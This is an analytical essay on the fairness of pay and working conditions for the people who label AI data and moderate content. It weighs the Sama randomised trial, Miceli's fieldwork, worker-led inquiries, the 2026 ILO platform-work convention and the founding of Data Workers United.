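Whether annotators' pay is fair depends on what it is compared with, so publishing their earnings would not settle the question. Supporters of impact sourcing compare a data job with what the worker would otherwise be doing. Miceli and her co-authors compare low wages with the value workers create for clients, and ask why the industry recruits so many people who can't afford to refuse.

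### The case for impact sourcing

In Kenya, 83.6% of jobs were informal in 2018, and young people without experience had little chance of getting a formal one. An impact-sourcing company offers them training, a contract and a start in formal employment. Its supporters only have to show that the pay is better than what these workers could get elsewhere, not that it is good by European standards.

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) tested this with a randomised trial in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. Sama labels data for clients such as Google and Walmart, and runs a free ten-day course in digital skills. The researchers divided 1,115 applicants into three groups. A control group of 281 got nothing, 286 took the course but could not apply for jobs at Sama, and 548 took the course and were referred to Sama, which still interviewed them before hiring.

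After about two and a half years, people who received both the course and the referral earned 37% more than the control group. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points below the control group's 30%. They also had nearly 59% more savings, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. The earnings gain was larger for women (60%) than for men (26%). Only about half of the referred group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those it hired was probably larger.

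After 16 months, people who had only taken the course were earning less than people who had never taken it, perhaps because they were holding out for digital jobs. The benefit therefore came from the job, which weakens any claim that impact sourcing mainly gives people skills they can sell anywhere.

Longer hours account for much of the rise in earnings. The referred group worked 22% more hours than the control group, so average pay per hour rose by only about 12%. Sama's average package of $301 a month, including benefits, was about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. That is roughly $1.50 an hour for 22 nine-hour shifts.

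### Does the model depend on poverty?

Miceli and colleagues argue that companies often hire people from vulnerable backgrounds to keep them dependent. Their best evidence is Alamo's rule of rejecting candidates who might find work elsewhere. A supporter of impact sourcing would reply that the rule gives scarce jobs to the people who need them most. Both descriptions fit, because the people who most need a job are also the most dependent on keeping it.

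Miceli and colleagues report that Alamo's minimum wage of $1.70 an hour left workers far below the poverty line in 2019, when inflation was 53.8%. Yet all the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed there were satisfied. One of them, Nati, took the job when she and her mother were both out of work, and rose from annotator to quality analyst. She said she now had "a desk, a future". Several of her colleagues were the first in their families to have a steady income after generations of informal cleaning or construction work.

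The workers also had complaints, mainly about fixed shifts and a ban on working from home that did not apply to managers or other departments. In 2019 they were negotiating for remote work and a better healthcare plan. The company allowed remote work in 2020, probably in part because of the pandemic. Evidently, people with few alternatives can still bargain, at least when they have permanent contracts and share an office.

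The company in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers paid per picture. Most of those interviewed liked the pay and the flexible hours, but many wanted steadier work. The founder had suggested the interviewees, so the researchers may have missed people with more serious grievances.

People judge a job against the ones they had before, so workers' satisfaction doesn't refute the group's argument. Nor does the Sama trial, which shows that a job at Sama was better than what applicants could otherwise find in Nairobi. Miceli and her co-authors could accept that and still object that clients profit from how poor the alternatives are.

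The trial offers some evidence on whether these jobs keep people dependent. Former Sama employees still earned considerably more than the control group, so their experience probably helped them elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than the main result because employees weren't randomly assigned to leave.

Workers' dependence on data work also varies between countries. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports that data work was the main source of income for 75% of the Venezuelan platform workers it covers, but only 31% of the Argentines and 34% of the Brazilians. The Argentines averaged about $83 a month, and a third earned almost nothing. Most of them used the platforms to top up other income, so the group's fieldwork in Venezuela describes an extreme case of dependence.

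A reasonable test of fairness is whether workers can complain, organise or turn down a task without losing their livelihood. Outsourced work can pass this test even where poverty persists, and Alamo's permanent staff came closer to having this freedom than the freelancers in Sofia or the platform workers in Venezuela. But a wage below the poverty line is still hard to call fair, even if the worker's last job paid much less.

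### How data workers investigate their own workplaces

By 2023 Miceli had come to doubt her own research. She writes in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that she had built a career on data workers' stories, but their conditions had not changed. She started the Data Workers' Inquiry so that workers could do the research themselves.

The project's method, Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology (WIRM), takes its name from a questionnaire that Karl Marx published in 1880. Marx put 100 questions to French workers because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions, and that they would have to improve those conditions themselves. WIRM adds ideas from participatory action research, in which the people being studied help run the research and use it to change their situation.

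The organisers recruit people who do data work for platforms or BPO companies and already belong to a union, works council or similar group. These workers tend to have the experience and contacts to handle the risks. Each works 50 to 70 hours over two or three months for 35 euros an hour, the same as an entry-level researcher in Germany.

These "community researchers" take a course in research methods and get an adviser from the organising team. They choose their own question, then interview or survey their colleagues. Each manages a budget for paying participants and hiring help, such as an illustrator or a translator. They also choose the format, which might be a report, a comic or a podcast, and they own the result.

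Many of the workers have signed non-disclosure agreements and could lose their jobs for speaking out. Nearly a third have stayed anonymous, according to Salim Wagner in *Rethinking the Inquiry*. The organisers disguise voices and faces where necessary, and local lawyers check each piece before publication.

*Our Methodology*, from the Data Workers' Inquiry, calls the organisers "informed outsiders" who train and advise the workers, raise the money and let the workers make the decisions. Some community researchers wanted more direction and were frustrated when they didn't get it. The team had updated Marx's questionnaire and cut it to 20 questions, but even the short version was of little use. One worker pointed out that asking colleagues about their salaries was pointless because they all earned about the same. The team now suggests interview questions and helps more with the writing.

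Counts of the project's size differ because they cover different things. The paper on WIRM reports 25 workers from ten countries, who produced 21 works between 2023 and 2025. The Data Workers' Inquiry website gives nine countries for the whole project, but attributes the inquiries it lists to 19 people in six countries.

### What the inquiries found

Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content for Meta at Sama, interviewed migrant women who had worked there with her. Her illustrated booklet, *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*, describes sexual, physical and mental abuse and explains how reliance on work visas made the women more vulnerable. During her research, Ranta learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. She and the organisers raised money that got 11 women home.

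Ranta's findings and those of the Sama trial can both be right. The trial followed young people in Nairobi who had applied for a course and mostly went on to ordinary annotation or other work, while Ranta interviewed migrants who moderated social media. An average rise in earnings also doesn't show how a company treats its worst-off employees, and the trial's phone surveys mainly covered income, employment and well-being.

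In Germany, three people who moderated Facebook and Instagram for the outsourcing company Telus Digital made a podcast with their colleagues. They named Telus and Meta despite strict non-disclosure agreements, and spoke German so that nobody would recognise their accents in English. They reported that their trade union, ver.di, had given them no legal protection. They set out their demands in a letter to members of the European Parliament, and Miceli read it out at a hearing. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan platform worker living in Colombia, also testified at the Parliament, using a statement she had written with other workers.

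Newer inquiries deal with more intimate work. Michael Geoffrey Asia's *The Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, a report on posing as AI companions, argues that the work turns human emotion into data. James Mojez Oyange, writing about requests for photographs of workers' feet, argues that the human body has become raw material. Susana Opazo describes how filming her housework for robot training affects her. In the group's earlier fieldwork, pay outweighed workers' worries about privacy. The newer accounts suggest that workers can accept the pay and still be bothered by what they are selling.

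### How far to trust worker-led research

An academic visiting Sama would have struggled to get the interviews that Ranta got. Ranta's colleagues had reason to trust her, and she knew enough about their lives to ask about visas. Workers can also spot a useless question before anyone wastes time on it, as the question about salaries shows.

The project's main weakness is how it selects participants. It recruits only people who are already organised, so it is likely to hear more from workers with grievances than from someone like Nati. It can show that a practice exists, and sometimes how it works, but not how common it is. The lawyers check whether a piece could get its author into trouble, not whether it is accurate, and anonymity makes independent checks harder.

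The project is also openly political. WIRM is committed to fighting exploitation, and its principles put findings that serve workers' interests ahead of academic prestige. One community researcher supported neoliberal economics and criticised socialism, which made the organisers wonder whether they had assumed that workers would share their views. But open advocacy is easier to allow for than hidden interests, and more conventional research has its own problems with access, as when Sama was a partner in the trial of its own programme.

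Miceli and her colleagues describe other difficulties. Interviewing people about violence retraumatised some community researchers, and Miceli wishes she had brought in a therapist sooner. She felt that each edit she suggested to a worker's draft was a small betrayal. Universities didn't always recognise podcasts and comics as research, and people asked what the academics had contributed if the workers had done everything. Salim Wagner acknowledges that the project could not fundamentally change participants' material conditions.

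The inquiries would be most useful as a first stage. Workers could identify the problems, and researchers could then ask about those problems in a survey of randomly chosen people at a company, including those who don't belong to a union. Researchers repeating the Sama trial could ask about harassment, visas and dismissal as well as income.

### The new convention on platform work

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted its first treaty on platform work. Before the vote, *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) recommended five changes to the draft. The table compares them with the final text, as De Stefano (2026) quotes it in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*.

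| What the team recommended | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| Name mental health explicitly in the rules on safety | Governments must act to prevent accidents, diseases and "other injuries" to health; the article does not name mental health |
| Limit non-disclosure agreements that stop workers from talking or organising | Governments must protect freedom of association; the articles on rights, pay and data set no limit on such agreements |
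| Count training, waiting and preparation as paid time | Platforms must pay what they owe on time and in full; the article on pay does not define working time |
| Extend human review to rejected tasks, including part-finished work and who owns it | Workers can ask for a review, with "appropriate human involvement", if an automated decision stops a payment they are due or closes their account |
| Let workers carry a record of their skills and experience between platforms | Workers can request access to their personal data, and its correction or deletion |

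The right to a review may not help workers when a client rejects a whole batch of tasks but keeps the data. The right applies only to automated decisions, so it might not cover a client who rejects the work manually. A platform could also argue that its terms require no payment for rejected work.

Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks this right should protect people from harmful online content. That is a broad reading of the rule for content moderators, because their distress may build up over months without any single video posing an imminent danger.

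The convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed, who include many data workers on platforms.

Most BPO employees are probably not covered. The convention applies to employees as well as the self-employed, but only if a "digital labour platform" organises or facilitates their work using automated decision-making systems. At Alamo, managers put teams together and hand out projects, so the company doesn't look like a platform. A BPO company that supplies workers to a platform would count as an intermediary, and those workers would be covered. It is less clear whether a BPO company's own staff are covered when it uses software to assign their tasks.

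During the negotiations, the labour rights organisation Equidem warned about this gap in *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Must Include Outsourced and Migrant Workers*, which argued that the protections under discussion overlooked millions of outsourced workers. None of the five recommendations from Salim Wagner and her co-authors would have closed the gap, because their report was about platform workers. The people Ranta interviewed at Sama and the moderators at Telus could therefore gain little from the treaty.

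Governments, employers and unions adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The United States voted against it and Argentina abstained. Countries still have to ratify it and write it into their own laws. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a companion document with more detailed guidance.

### Data Workers United

Workers are already organising without the treaty. Moderators in Germany have set up works councils at TikTok and at the outsourcing companies Telus and Majorel, and content moderators in Spain have gone on strike. In Kenya, annotators founded the Data Labelers Association, whose launch event the Data Workers' Inquiry helped to organise.

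In late November 2026, more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a network meant to connect such efforts. Data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States founded the network with DAIR and Superrr, a Berlin non-profit that supports works councils at technology companies. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* does not list the Weizenbaum Institute among the founders.

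At the launch, one participant asked how to organise where no community of data workers exists yet. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised starting by talking to other people and collecting information. Over the next two years the network plans to offer training and support in labour disputes, with money from a philanthropic organisation linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027.
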